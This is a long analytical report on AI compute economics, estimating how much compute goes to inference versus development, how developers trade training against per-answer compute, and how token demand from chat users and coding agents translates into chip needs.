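If inference grows 20 percent a year faster than development in every unit, it overtakes development after about 16 months when measured by capacity in H100e, and after more than seven years when measured by operations done. It overtook development almost four years ago when measured by number of chips. These dates for the same company span 11 years, more than the eight years between Futurum's and ABI Research's dates.

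Sales figures are also biased because they cover only new chips, while much inference runs on chips that developers bought for training a few years earlier. Nvidia said in early 2024 that inference had accounted for about 40 percent of its data center revenue over the previous year. The company had to estimate this because it sells largely to cloud companies and server makers, and they or their customers decide how to use the chips. Shipment data that separate training servers from inference servers have the same weakness, because they classify servers by the use the seller expected, and buyers can later switch a server from one use to the other.

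The reported split between development and inference depends as much on which chips are counted as on the unit of measurement. Some figures cover only rented cloud capacity, while others cover all AI chips. CoreWeave's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, so any split it reports for its own data centers will largely reflect how those developers use compute. It won't include Meta's recommendation systems or Google's use of its own TPUs.

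The number of chips in use allows a rough estimate of how much compute the world uses for inference. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five largest developers used about 6 million of them. If those developers used 40 to 50 percent of their compute for inference, as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done, that is 2.4 to 3 million H100e. Most of the other 10 million must have run inference, because their users train fewer large models, but there is no good measurement of the share. A share of 60 to 90 percent would add 6 to 9 million H100e.

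Inference used a total of 8.4 to 12 million H100e, or 52 to 75 percent of running capacity. Most of the uncertainty in this range comes from the assumption about the 10 million H100e outside the leading laboratories, the part about which least is known. If recommendation systems used 2 million H100e, all for inference, excluding them lowers the range to 46 to 71 percent.

Deloitte's estimate that inference made up half of AI compute in 2025 is just below the wider range and inside the narrower one. Its forecast of two thirds for 2026 is plausible under either definition. But a forecast based on such a broad range would be hard to prove wrong, so the agreement is weak evidence.

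### The direction and the level

OpenAI's inference share rose between 2024 and 2025, but the size of the increase differs between sources. In the reported figures, inference spending rose from about a third of development spending to roughly equal to it, a 2.8-fold increase in the ratio. In the audited accounts, cost of revenue grew 2.8-fold and research and development 2.5-fold, so the ratio of the two rose only 15 percent. The audited figures include salaries and other costs besides compute, which may hide part of the change. The reported figures may exaggerate it because they combine leaks from different years that may define inference differently.

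The two rates lead to very different forecasts for 2026. Starting from an even split, OpenAI's inference share would reach 54 percent if the ratio of inference to development compute grows by 15 percent, or 74 percent if it grows 2.8-fold. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so inference would take either $27 billion or $37 billion. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the difference would pay for about 670,000 H100e all year. Epoch AI has published no split for 2026, and the evidence supports little more precision than a central guess of 60 percent, plus or minus 10 points.

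Inference could account for anywhere from a third to two thirds of Anthropic's compute in 2026. The company's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, while its compute expense was less than 5 times as high. This makes a rising inference share more likely than a falling one, but an increase in the margin to 80 percent would reverse that.

The world's inference share should change more slowly than the leading developers' own inference shares, because those developers hold a growing part of the world's compute and use a smaller proportion of it for inference than everyone else does. For example, if they have 38 percent of the compute and use 45 percent of it for inference, while everyone else uses 75 percent of theirs, the world's inference share is 64 percent. If the leading developers grow to half of the compute and raise their inference share to 55 percent, the world's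 share rises only to 65 percent. The number of chips serving users could still multiply in that time, since the whole stock is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

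## Weighing more training against more compute per answer

A developer can improve its model's answers by using more compute for training or more compute for each answer. It pays for the training once, but it pays for the answers every time someone asks a question. This choice helps explain why leading developers spend comparable amounts on development and inference, and helps predict whether that balance can last as use of their models grows.

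### When serving a model costs as much as training it

Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes, against about 6 in training. If a model has N active parameters, trains on D tokens and then serves T tokens to users, inference has used as much compute as training when:

2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D

Because the number of parameters cancels out, a model of any size trained on 20 trillion tokens reaches this point after serving 60 trillion. At 200 billion tokens a day, that takes 300 days.

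Inference catches up with training sooner in chip time than in FLOP. If utilization is 40 percent in training and 10 percent in inference, inference has used as much chip time as training after 15 trillion tokens. If reinforcement learning doubles the model's training compute, the break-even in FLOP rises from 60 trillion tokens to 120 trillion.

### Training a smaller model for longer

In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a developer gets the most from a fixed training budget with about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio became known as "Chinchilla-optimal", after the model they built with it. They described pretraining loss as:

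L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more data, so a smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on enough extra data. This takes more compute in training but less for every later answer.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the combination of N and D that minimizes lifetime compute, 6ND + 2NT, at a fixed loss. No general formula gives the answer, so they found it numerically. Calculus does give a condition that the best combination must meet:

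αA/N^α = (1 + T/3D) × βB/D^β

The left side is proportional to the benefit of 1 percent more parameters, and βB/D^β to the benefit of 1 percent more data. With no users, T is zero and the two benefits should be equal. At the break-even point, T = 3D, extra parameters are worth adding only if they help at least twice as much as the same percentage of extra data, because a larger model also uses more compute for every answer.

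Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer expecting to serve 2 trillion tokens could match the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal model with 13 billion parameters by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. Inference would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP less and training about 0.7 × 10^22 more, reducing total compute by 17 percent. With 10 trillion tokens to serve, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data could replace one with 30 billion parameters. Training would take 29 percent more compute and each answer 55 percent less, reducing the total by 28 percent. When a developer expects to serve far fewer tokens than it trains on, the Chinchilla ratio of training data to parameters is close to the best choice.

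To test how much small models gain from longer training, researchers trained 47 of them on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving, but at high ratios extra data helped less than predicted by a formula fitted to ordinary training runs, so the real savings are likely to be smaller than the calculated ones. The supply of useful text is another limit, as *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points out. Alibaba trained Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens, 1,200 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. A model with 500 billion parameters would need 12,000 trillion tokens for the same ratio.

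For language models in general, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimates that this method can cut the compute per answer to about a fifth by using about 16 times as much training compute. Frontier developers seem to use it only moderately. Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 series was trained on 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, which is three to six times the Chinchilla ratio.

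### Spending more on each answer

Developers can also keep the model as it is and use more compute for each answer. With a reasoning model, this means longer intermediate working. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 95 percent of inference cost across the reasoning models in the study.

Repeated sampling is a second method. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

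1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But a user benefits only if a person or program can recognize the correct attempt. A program can test code, but a lawyer might have to read all ten versions of a legal opinion. Search, the third method, scores partial solutions and continues only the promising ones, as game-playing programs do when they look ahead.

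OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model, o1, shows how much the first two methods can improve results. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent. Using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent, a gain of 19 points over a single attempt for about 1,000 times as much compute per problem.

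Customers now make part of this choice themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models come in three sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). In Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, GPT-6 Astra produced 1,906 tokens for a short drawing prompt at low effort and 12,638 for the same prompt at maximum, and the cost rose from about 10 cents to 63.

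Repeated sampling makes small models trained on a lot of data even more attractive, because they can make more attempts with the same inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models given equal training compute and equal inference compute. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts with the compute that a model with 901 million needed for one. The smaller model scored 58 percent and the larger one 18 percent, with any correct attempt counted as a success. Because of this scoring rule, and because all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, the advantage could be much smaller for frontier models on work that is hard to check.

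### How much accuracy the extra compute buys

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of accuracy on AIME against compute per answer, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The points lie roughly on a straight line, so each equal step in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by about the same factor. Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, reads the chart as showing accuracy rising from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times as much inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he finds similar slopes for several other models and benchmarks.

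In the same announcement's chart for reinforcement learning, 100 times as much training compute raised accuracy only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the chart has few data points, and training methods have probably improved since.

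Newer measurements cover harder tasks and much larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual limit, and the last column converts this to the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

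| Benchmark | Token limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
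| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain came from a small increase in tokens, and its curve was still rising at the limit, while the curves for SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench had nearly flattened. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only twelve problems and the gain varied greatly between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they did not, but few real users can provide that feedback on a hard question.

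McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best one. This helped a lot on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam but little on the coding and mathematics benchmarks, where one long attempt did nearly as well. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget because they made better use of a single long attempt.

More reasoning can also make answers worse. Wani and colleagues found that moving GPT-5.2 from medium effort to its highest setting lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by half a point. Judging by their efficiency scores, the highest setting used about three times as many tokens. Longer reasoning also can't supply facts the model never learned. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, the same change added 1.5 points for almost six times as many tokens.

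*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports an earlier turning point in smaller open-weight models. They did best with about 1,500 reasoning tokens on easy mathematics problems and up to 8,000 on hard ones, while going beyond 12,000 lowered accuracy overall. The experiment made models continue by adding the word "Wait" when they would have stopped. That may lower accuracy more than letting a model decide when to stop, so the 12,000-token limit is weak evidence about frontier agents that use millions of tokens.

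Agents also use more compute because people give them longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a cybersecurity or software task rises by a factor of about 1.6 to 2 when the time a skilled person would take doubles. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this growth from using more compute to do the same task better. If an agent costs twice as much to run on a job that would take a person twice as long, it has not become more expensive relative to human labour. But it still needs twice the chip time, so a forecaster has to count both kinds of growth.

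### The case for spending equally on training and inference

In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that most of these techniques can cut either training or inference compute about tenfold, in exchange for increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) concludes that developers should therefore spend similar amounts on training and inference.

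Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it can use ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for each answer without losing quality, the total falls from 101 units to 20. Any very uneven split allows a similar saving. If increasing one amount by any factor lets the developer reduce the other by the same factor, the total is lowest when the two amounts are equal.

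If the exchange is not one for one, suppose β factors of ten in training replace α factors of ten in inference. Starting from training compute C and inference compute I, the developer can move along the line of equal quality by changing t in:

total compute = C × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

If the original split minimizes the total, a tiny change in t leaves the total unchanged. This requires αI = βC, so the inference share should be β/(α + β). The exchange rate only has to hold near the developer's current split for this rule to apply.

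The published exchange rates can be put into this rule. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that, on a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match a 10^25 FLOP model that used 111,300. The first model had a tenth of the training compute and needed about 14 times as many tokens. The other rates in the table are Epoch AI's estimates from 2023.

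| Way of trading training for inference | Factors of ten in training | Factors of ten in inference | Inference share at lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 63% |
| Longer reasoning on GPQA | 1.0 | 1.2 | 46% |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 1.0 | 1.45 | 41% |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3.0 | 6.0 | 33% |

The GPQA row is based on the assumption that each token takes the same amount of compute in both models. If the model with less training also has a third as many active parameters, each of its tokens takes a third as much compute, and the inference share rises to about 60 percent.

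These results are close to the 35 to 55 percent that OpenAI seems to have spent on inference in 2025, but the agreement depends on what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI's inference bill was nearly four times the cost of its final training runs but about a third of its total development spending. Experiments belong on the training side of the rule if they improve the final model, since the developer pays for them once no matter how many people use the model. But nobody has measured how much quality an extra dollar of experiments buys. The rule is also about cost, so equal spending need not mean equal FLOP.

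### Where equal spending breaks down

One training run can serve any number of users, so spending on training and inference can stay equal only as long as the developer can keep adjusting the model. Suppose quality depends on training compute multiplied by the compute used per answer. If customers ask 100 times as many questions, the cheapest way to maintain quality is to train with 10 times as much compute and use a tenth as much for each answer. Training and inference spending then both rise tenfold and remain equal.

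But this uses the full tenfold saving that Epoch AI expects from one technique. Because the techniques partly overlap, combining them might save only a factor of 100 or somewhat more. After that, more training no longer reduces the compute per answer by much, and inference grows in proportion to use. Another hundredfold increase in questions would then raise inference to about 99 percent of total compute.

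A developer also has to choose a model's size before it knows how many people will use it. If it plans for an even split of compute between training and inference, and demand is ten times as high as expected, inference takes 91 percent of the model's lifetime compute. The developer can correct the mistake only by training a replacement.

How much inference compute it takes to replace training compute also depends on the task, as the results for mathematics and medical advice show. Epoch AI thinks developers can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute with five or six of inference compute for coding problems and formal proofs, where a computer can easily check every attempt. For questions that depend on specific facts, extra inference may replace hardly any training. One model has to serve all these uses, so no single split between training and inference minimizes compute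 for each of them.

The right balance also depends on how many answers a customer needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a FLOP of training improves every answer, while a FLOP of inference improves only one. A company that needs a single important proof should therefore use a lot of compute on that answer, while a free chatbot that gets a billion questions a day should use a well-trained small model.

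Besides trying to provide a fixed quality at the lowest cost, a company may train a much larger model to be the first to offer something an older model can't do at any budget. Equal spending on training and inference is therefore a reasonable starting point for a large developer with an adjustable product, but a poor constraint on a long forecast. The inference share could rise well above half if use grows rapidly, or fall below half if developers race to train better models.

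### Turning costly answers into cheaper models

Developers can use compute-heavy answers to reduce the compute that later answers need. In distillation, a large model writes many worked solutions, the developer keeps the good ones, and a smaller model trains on them. The smaller model learns to produce similar solutions directly, often with fewer tokens. This makes inference part of training, a use that *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes from serving customers.

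For example, suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 100 million solutions of 10,000 tokens each. This takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training an existing model with 40 billion active parameters on the resulting trillion tokens takes another 2.4 × 10^23. If the smaller model can solve the same problems with 5,000 tokens, each answer takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^15, a 20-fold reduction. After about 137 million answers, the compute saved equals the compute used to generate the solutions and train the smaller model.

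Ord worries that reasoning models impose a lasting cost, since developers have to pay for long reasoning every time someone uses one. Epoch AI replies that this cost falls as the same capability becomes cheaper. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Causes of such savings include distillation, better training, more efficient software and faster chips.

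Epoch AI roughly estimated in February 2026 that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) later measured a fall by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023 across five benchmarks. These rates may be too high for everyday work, because distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks and can be less reliable elsewhere. Models below a certain size also probably can't be capable general agents.

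A lower cost per task reduces the number of chips needed only if people don't run many more tasks. In Epoch AI's illustration, an AI agent can first reproduce a complex piece of software for $50,000, and two years later it can do so for $500. A few companies might pay the original price, but the number of such tasks could grow more than a hundredfold once the price falls to $500.

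## Measuring the growth of token demand from users and agents

When AI work gets cheaper, people ask for more of it, so a forecast of chip needs depends on how much people will use AI models. The computing work they demand in a day is the product of four factors:

inference compute = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × compute per token

A task can be one question to a chatbot or a program that an agent spends hours writing. Companies rarely publish the factors separately, but some publish the number of tokens they process, which is the product of the first three.

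### How many tokens the world processes

The number of tokens Google processes each month rose from 9.7 trillion in spring 2024 to 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10^15) by May 2026, according to *I/O 2026* by its chief executive (Pichai, 2026). The latest figure is about 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, including Search and the Gemini chatbot. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares this with an estimate from the research firm Exponential View that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI estimates that both Google's volume and the total are growing around 10× a year.

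Other estimates put growth well above or below 10×. Exponential View's next report put the world total at more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026, 14 times the level of a year earlier, according to The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. The investment site I/O Fund reports that Goldman Sachs estimated only 5.6 quadrillion a month for 2026, up from 1.7 quadrillion in mid-2025. I/O Fund's own estimate of the current total was 11 quadrillion a month.

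The best recent data on token growth come from Google's API, which other companies' software uses to access Google's models. The API processed 7 billion tokens a minute according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and nearly 32 billion a year later according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

| Tokens processed | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
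| Google, all products | 480 trillion a month (May 2025) | 3.2 quadrillion (May 2026) | 6.7× |
| Google, all products | 980 trillion a month (July 2025) | 3.2 quadrillion (May 2026) | 4.1× |
| Google, API only | 7 billion a minute (Q3 2025) | 32 billion (Q3 2026) | 4.6× |
| World, Exponential View | about 2.1 quadrillion a month (mid-2025) | 30 quadrillion (mid-2026) | 14× |
| World, Goldman Sachs | 1.7 quadrillion a month (mid-2025) | 5.6 quadrillion (2026) | 3.3× |

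According to *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, Google's total doubled in two months in mid-2025, reaching the 980 trillion tokens that Tunguz quotes. Excluding that jump, the total has grown at about the same rate as the API, so 10× a year overstates Google's recent growth.

The two world estimates nearly agree for 2025 but differ more than fivefold for 2026. Goldman's 2026 figure looks too low. If Google's total kept pace with its API, it was processing about 3.7 quadrillion tokens a month by mid-2026. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for businesses, says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, or about 0.8 quadrillion a month. Together, these would leave only 1.1 quadrillion of Goldman's monthly total for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, all of China and everyone else.

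Exponential View's figure, by contrast, looks too high. If the world's token volume grew 14-fold while Google's grew about fourfold, the other providers' combined volume must have grown more than 20-fold in a year. That is possible, since Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its token volume may have grown faster because prices fell. But Anthropic was growing unusually fast, and it would be surprising if the rest of the industry had grown even faster.

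OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, probably handles less than 2 percent of the world's tokens. *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026), from the investment firm Activant, puts the share at 5 to 10 percent, which can't be right. The paper also puts Fireworks' volume at nine times OpenRouter's, which means OpenRouter handles about 84 trillion tokens a month. If that were 5 percent of the total, the world would process 1.7 quadrillion tokens a month, about half of what Google alone processed in May. OpenRouter's small share matters because analysts rely on it for much of what they know about the size and purpose of requests.

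If Google's other products have grown as fast as its API since May, Google was processing about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month by October 2026, or 2 billion a second. If the world total grew 40 percent between July and September, as Google's API did, Exponential View's estimate of that total rises to about 42 quadrillion a month, or 16 billion a second. This world estimate could easily be too high by a factor of two or three.

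These are volumes served, which can be lower than demand. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google was still "supply constrained" in July.

### Users and how much they ask for

The number of users now explains little of the growth. The Gemini app went from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to more than 900 million a year later, while daily requests grew more than sevenfold. The average monthly user therefore made about three times as many requests, partly because people opened the app more often. Daily users tripled over roughly the same period.

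Rijo notes that the app had just over a billion monthly users by October 2026, only 5 percent more than in July. Google's API traffic grew 40 percent in the same three months. The AI summaries in Google Search already reach 2.5 billion people a month, so their audience can only roughly triple before it includes everyone on Earth.

Tasks per user have no such ceiling. A person can hold only so many conversations in a day, but an agent can work while its user is asleep, and one user can run several. Google's Gemini Spark, for example, runs around the clock on Google's servers. Pichai also reported that Google's own AI tools for programmers went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. Google's workforce can't have grown sixfold in two months, so nearly all of this came from more use per person or more tokens per task. (Such internal use counts as development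 when it helps to build models.)

Evidence from outside Google is thinner. The Business Engineer reports that the share of OpenRouter prompts that led a model to use a tool rose from about 5 percent in January 2026 to 15 percent by mid-year. Alderson, a software developer who writes about AI capacity, cites the number of code changes programmers saved to GitHub, which roughly doubled over three months in early 2026, an annualized rate of about 14×. Alderson calls this a crude proxy. An agent may save its work more often than a person would, and much AI use doesn't involve GitHub.

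### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent needs the full history of a task, including the results of its earlier actions, to decide what to do next. The software therefore resends that history to the model at every step.

Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each of 50 steps it writes 500 tokens, and a tool returns 1,500 more. The input is 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 108,000 at the last. In total:

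input = 50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2.95 million tokens

The agent writes only 25,000 tokens, so input exceeds output by 118 to 1.

Providers avoid most of the repeated work by storing the model's record of the earlier text, called the KV cache, and computing only the new part. In this example, the model processes each of the 108,000 tokens in the final input only once, and the other 2.84 million input tokens come from the cache. The costs in the table assume invented but realistic prices of $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million cached ones and $15 per million output tokens.

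| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 2,950,000 | 108,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 2,842,000 |
| Output tokens | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Total tokens counted | 2,975,000 | 2,975,000 |
| Tokens the model has to compute | 2,975,000 | 133,000 |
| Cost | $9.23 | $1.55 |

Caching cuts the computation by a factor of about 22 without changing the token count. The cost falls by a factor of only six, because cached tokens take up memory and the chip has to read them for every token it generates.

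Longer tasks widen the gap between total input tokens and the tokens the model has to compute. If the agent takes 100 steps instead of 50, it receives 3.7 times as many input tokens, 10.9 million, because both the number of steps and the average length of the history grow. With caching, the number of tokens the model has to compute only about doubles, to 258,000. If agents' tasks are getting longer, total token counts will grow faster than the work of processing new tokens.

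### What agents use in practice

Measurements from 2026 are consistent with this example. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents based on eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. According to The Business Engineer's summary, an average run used about 4.17 million tokens, compared with 3,390 for a chat about code and 1,190 for a single reasoning problem. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as the chats.

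Token use varies widely around the average. Across four runs of the same model on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so a customer who switches models can substantially change token demand while doing the same work. The time a person would need is also a poor predictor of an agent's token use. Of the problems that experts thought would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average problem in the group rated at over an hour.

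Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one newer model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times across five problems of the same kind. The median number of steps ranged from 12 to 38 and the median cost from $0.11 to $1.16. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum multiplied the cost by 3.6 to 6.5, depending on the problem. Cutting the instructions to a short description of what the user wanted raised the cost by about 30 percent, because the agent had to find out more for itself.

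In Smékal's runs, 96.3 percent of input tokens came from the cache, the same share as in the 50-step example. Output made up 2.7 percent of all tokens but 51 percent of the cost. Bai and colleagues found instead that cached input was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results are compatible. How the cost divides between output and cached input depends on each provider's prices and on how long the history gets, so no fixed formula converts an agent's tokens into money or chip time.

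Forecasters also need the size of a single request, since the number of tokens a chip can serve depends on it. Epoch AI cites OpenRouter usage data in which the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. In agentic coding, the average input is around 25,000 tokens. Each request is one step of a task, so a whole task can still use millions of tokens. OpenRouter's study covered more than 100 trillion tokens, according to the venture capital firm a16z, but OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and start-ups. Someone who asks Google a short question probably uses far fewer than 6,000 tokens.

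### If every programmer used AI like Meta's staff

Software engineers are the heaviest users of AI, so Epoch AI used them to estimate how large demand could become. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At 25 input tokens per output token, that is about a million output tokens per employee per day. Vickery and Sarracino give a higher total of 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days and note that an internal leaderboard ranked employees by token use. Some employees may have used tokens to raise their rank.

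Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that, if 80 percent of input tokens come from the cache, $300 buys 5 million output tokens and the accompanying input from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

The world has about 30 million software engineers. In a 2025 survey, 47 percent of developers used AI every day, and if that share holds for all software engineers, about 14 million are daily users. If each used Meta's average, they would need 14 trillion output tokens a day. If each reached Apple's spending limit using only Kimi K2.6, they would need about 350 trillion. Epoch AI gives the range as 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

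Both ends of the range are better read as possible future demand than as estimates of present use. If input is counted too, 14 million engineers would process almost 4 billion tokens a second at Meta's average and more than 100 billion at Apple's limit. Epoch AI put the world's total at about 5 billion a second, including every Google search summary, so most engineers must have been using far fewer tokens than Meta's staff.

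The cost is just as hard to believe. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 every day, the total would be about $1.5 trillion a year. Exponential View put the generative AI industry's total revenue at an annual rate of about $175 billion in mid-2026. The $300 allowance is also a maximum that few engineers will reach every day.

Uber is a more useful benchmark because it has set a limit on what it will pay. It used up its 2026 AI coding budget by April, with bills of $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, and then capped spending at $1,500 a month for each tool. At Epoch AI's prices for Claude Opus 4.7, $1,500 buys about 25 million output tokens, or roughly 800,000 a day, which is close to Meta's average. Even this is heavy use, since spending at the cap would put Uber among the top tenth of 70,000 American businesses for AI spending per employee. If all 14 million engineers spent $500 a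 month, the total would be about $85 billion a year, which is high but compatible with the industry's revenue.

In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. Fortune (2026) reported in September that by the summer, companies were watching costs more closely and customers were moving to simpler, cheaper models. Microsoft cancelled most of its internal licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But Google's API traffic still grew 40 percent in the third quarter, so cost-cutting seems to have affected the price customers paid per token more than the number of tokens they used.

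A forecast of token demand needs to account for price. Exponential View estimates that a 10 percent price cut leads to 12 to 18 percent more tokens, an elasticity of 1.2 to 1.8. Its average API price fell by about 90 percent in 18 months, from $17 to $2 per million tokens. At a constant elasticity, a 90 percent cut would multiply use by between 16 and 63. The effect of price alone is probably smaller, because models also improved a great deal in that time, and people would have used better models more even at the old price. Spending rose despite the falling prices. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and cited an economist who attributed the rise to companies running more agents.

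### From tokens to compute

Token counts mislead forecasters mainly because they combine cached input tokens, which take almost no new computation, with output tokens, which take the most chip time. If agents account for a growing share of tokens, the average token takes less computation to serve. Exponential View found that total tokens grew about 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026 and output tokens about 30-fold, excluding reasoning hidden from users. The output figure is better for comparison with chip capacity, although it omits hidden reasoning, which takes as much computation per token as a visible answer.

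Model size matters even more. Suppose a company processes 90 percent of its tokens with a model that has 5 billion active parameters and 10 percent with one that has 200 billion. The large model then accounts for 82 percent of the computation. If use of the small model grows tenfold and use of the large one doubles, the company reports 9.2 times as many tokens but does only 3.5 times as much computation.

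Compute per token is the least certain of the four factors because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, nobody outside the companies knows the average size of the models behind the published totals. Google's search summaries may well come from small models. Companies can also quickly change which models they use. In October 2026, Google limited free users of the Gemini app to Flash-Lite, the app's smallest model. This probably reduced the compute per token for a large share of the app's users. Falling average prices also suggest that compute per token has fallen, but they partly reflect better chips, more caching and lower profit margins.

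Some of the most inflated claims about agents come from confusing tokens with compute. *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of Exponential View's report posted on a forum for investment professionals, states that agents use 1,200 times as much compute as chat, but the study behind that number measured tokens. If an agent's model has to compute only 4.5 percent of the tokens, as in the 50-step example, it computes about 190,000 of the 4.17 million tokens in an average run. That is about 55 times as many as in a chat, assuming the same model and no caching in the chat. The real compute ratio is somewhat higher, because attending to a long history takes extra work for each token, but still far below 1,200.

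Under the four factors, demand would grow a million-fold in two years if, say, use grew 100-fold and compute per task grew 10,000-fold. Growth in use on that scale is plausible, since requests would grow about 50-fold in two years at the Gemini app's rate. A 10,000-fold rise in compute per task is not, because even if every chat had become an agent task, compute per task would have risen only about 55-fold and total demand around 2,700-fold. If a tenth of chats had become agent tasks, total demand would have risen a little over 300-fold. Google's token volume actually grew 330-fold between spring 2024 and May 2026. For computing work to have grown a million-fold, each token would have had to require 3,000 times as much compute as before, while the price of a token fell by about 90 percent.

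## Converting tokens into accelerators

The number of tokens that one chip can serve per second depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how fast each user wants the answer. The same rack of Nvidia chips might generate hundreds of thousands of tokens a second or only a few thousand.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the input. The whole input is available from the start, so the chips can work on thousands of tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

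For every token, each layer of the model calculates two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, attention compares that token with the earlier keys to find the relevant ones and combines their values. The KV cache stores these keys and values. Prefill fills the cache, and decode reads all of it for each new token and adds one entry.

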